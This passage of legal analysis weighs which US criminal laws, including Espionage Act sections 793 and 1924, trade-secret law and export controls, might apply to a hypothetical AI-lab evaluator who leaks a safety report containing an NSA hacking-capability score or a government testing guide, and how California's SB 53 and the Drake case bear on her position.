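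Other criminal laws could apply. Theft of trade secrets is a federal crime, but for the main offence prosecutors must prove an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. That would be hard to prove against an evaluator who only wanted to warn people. Violating export controls can also be a crime, and the action against Anthropic showed that the government is willing to apply those controls to AI models. The more immediate risk to the evaluator is that her employer would dismiss or sue her.

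### The report with the NSA score

Adding the score makes the report classified, even though most of its contents still belong to the company. Prosecutors could show that an intelligence agency produced the score and restricted who could see it. They could also use her clearance and any secrecy agreement she had signed to show that she knew the rules.

If she took the report home without permission, prosecutors could bring a retention charge. They would still have to prove that the score related to the national defense and that disclosure could do harm. She could argue that a single score reveals very little, especially if the company has already advertised the model's hacking ability. Prosecutors could reply that the score, combined with her detailed results, would help an adversary work out what the NSA's test measures.

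Section 1924, which makes it a crime to take classified documents home, covers only federal employees, contractors and consultants, so it might not apply to an employee of a company in a voluntary testing scheme. Section 793 of the Espionage Act is not limited to those groups.

Giving the report to a journalist would be more serious, and her wish to warn the public would not be a defence. If she told the journalist the score from memory, prosecutors would also have to prove she had reason to believe the score could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

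California's SB 53 may protect her if she sends the company report to the state's attorney general, but a state law cannot entitle anyone to receive federal secrets. She should therefore leave out the score. Without it, the report would normally be unclassified and still describe the same danger, provided nothing else in it came from the NSA.

That condition may be difficult to meet. If the evaluator has seen the classified tasks and designs a similar test for her company, the new test may contain classified information in a different form. A colleague without a clearance could invent the same test independently and discuss it much more freely. Clearances may therefore make a company's best-informed evaluators more cautious about discussing even their own work. A company could reduce the problem by keeping the people who handle the NSA's results separate from those who run its own safety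 tests, though the safety testers would then know less about what the government had found.

### The government guide

The guide is government property marked not for release, but that does not make it national defense information. The Act probably would not cover a guide to booking meetings and submitting forms, but it might cover one that described how the government protects models from theft, because a thief could use the details.

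Drake's case shows that people can be prosecuted over documents labeled unclassified. The judge let prosecutors pursue the charge over his meeting schedule, although they never had to prove it to a jury. The evaluator could argue, as Drake's lawyers did, that she trusted the government's label. Prosecutors could also consider charging her with stealing government property, which does not require the information to relate to national defense.

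The actual framework could put lab staff in a harder position than this invented guide would. An employee who received a copy in August could cite the White House official's statement as evidence that they had no reason to think it was classified. That defence would be much weaker for someone who kept the copy at home after reading the October letter, since a retention charge can depend on what a person knew while they still had the document.
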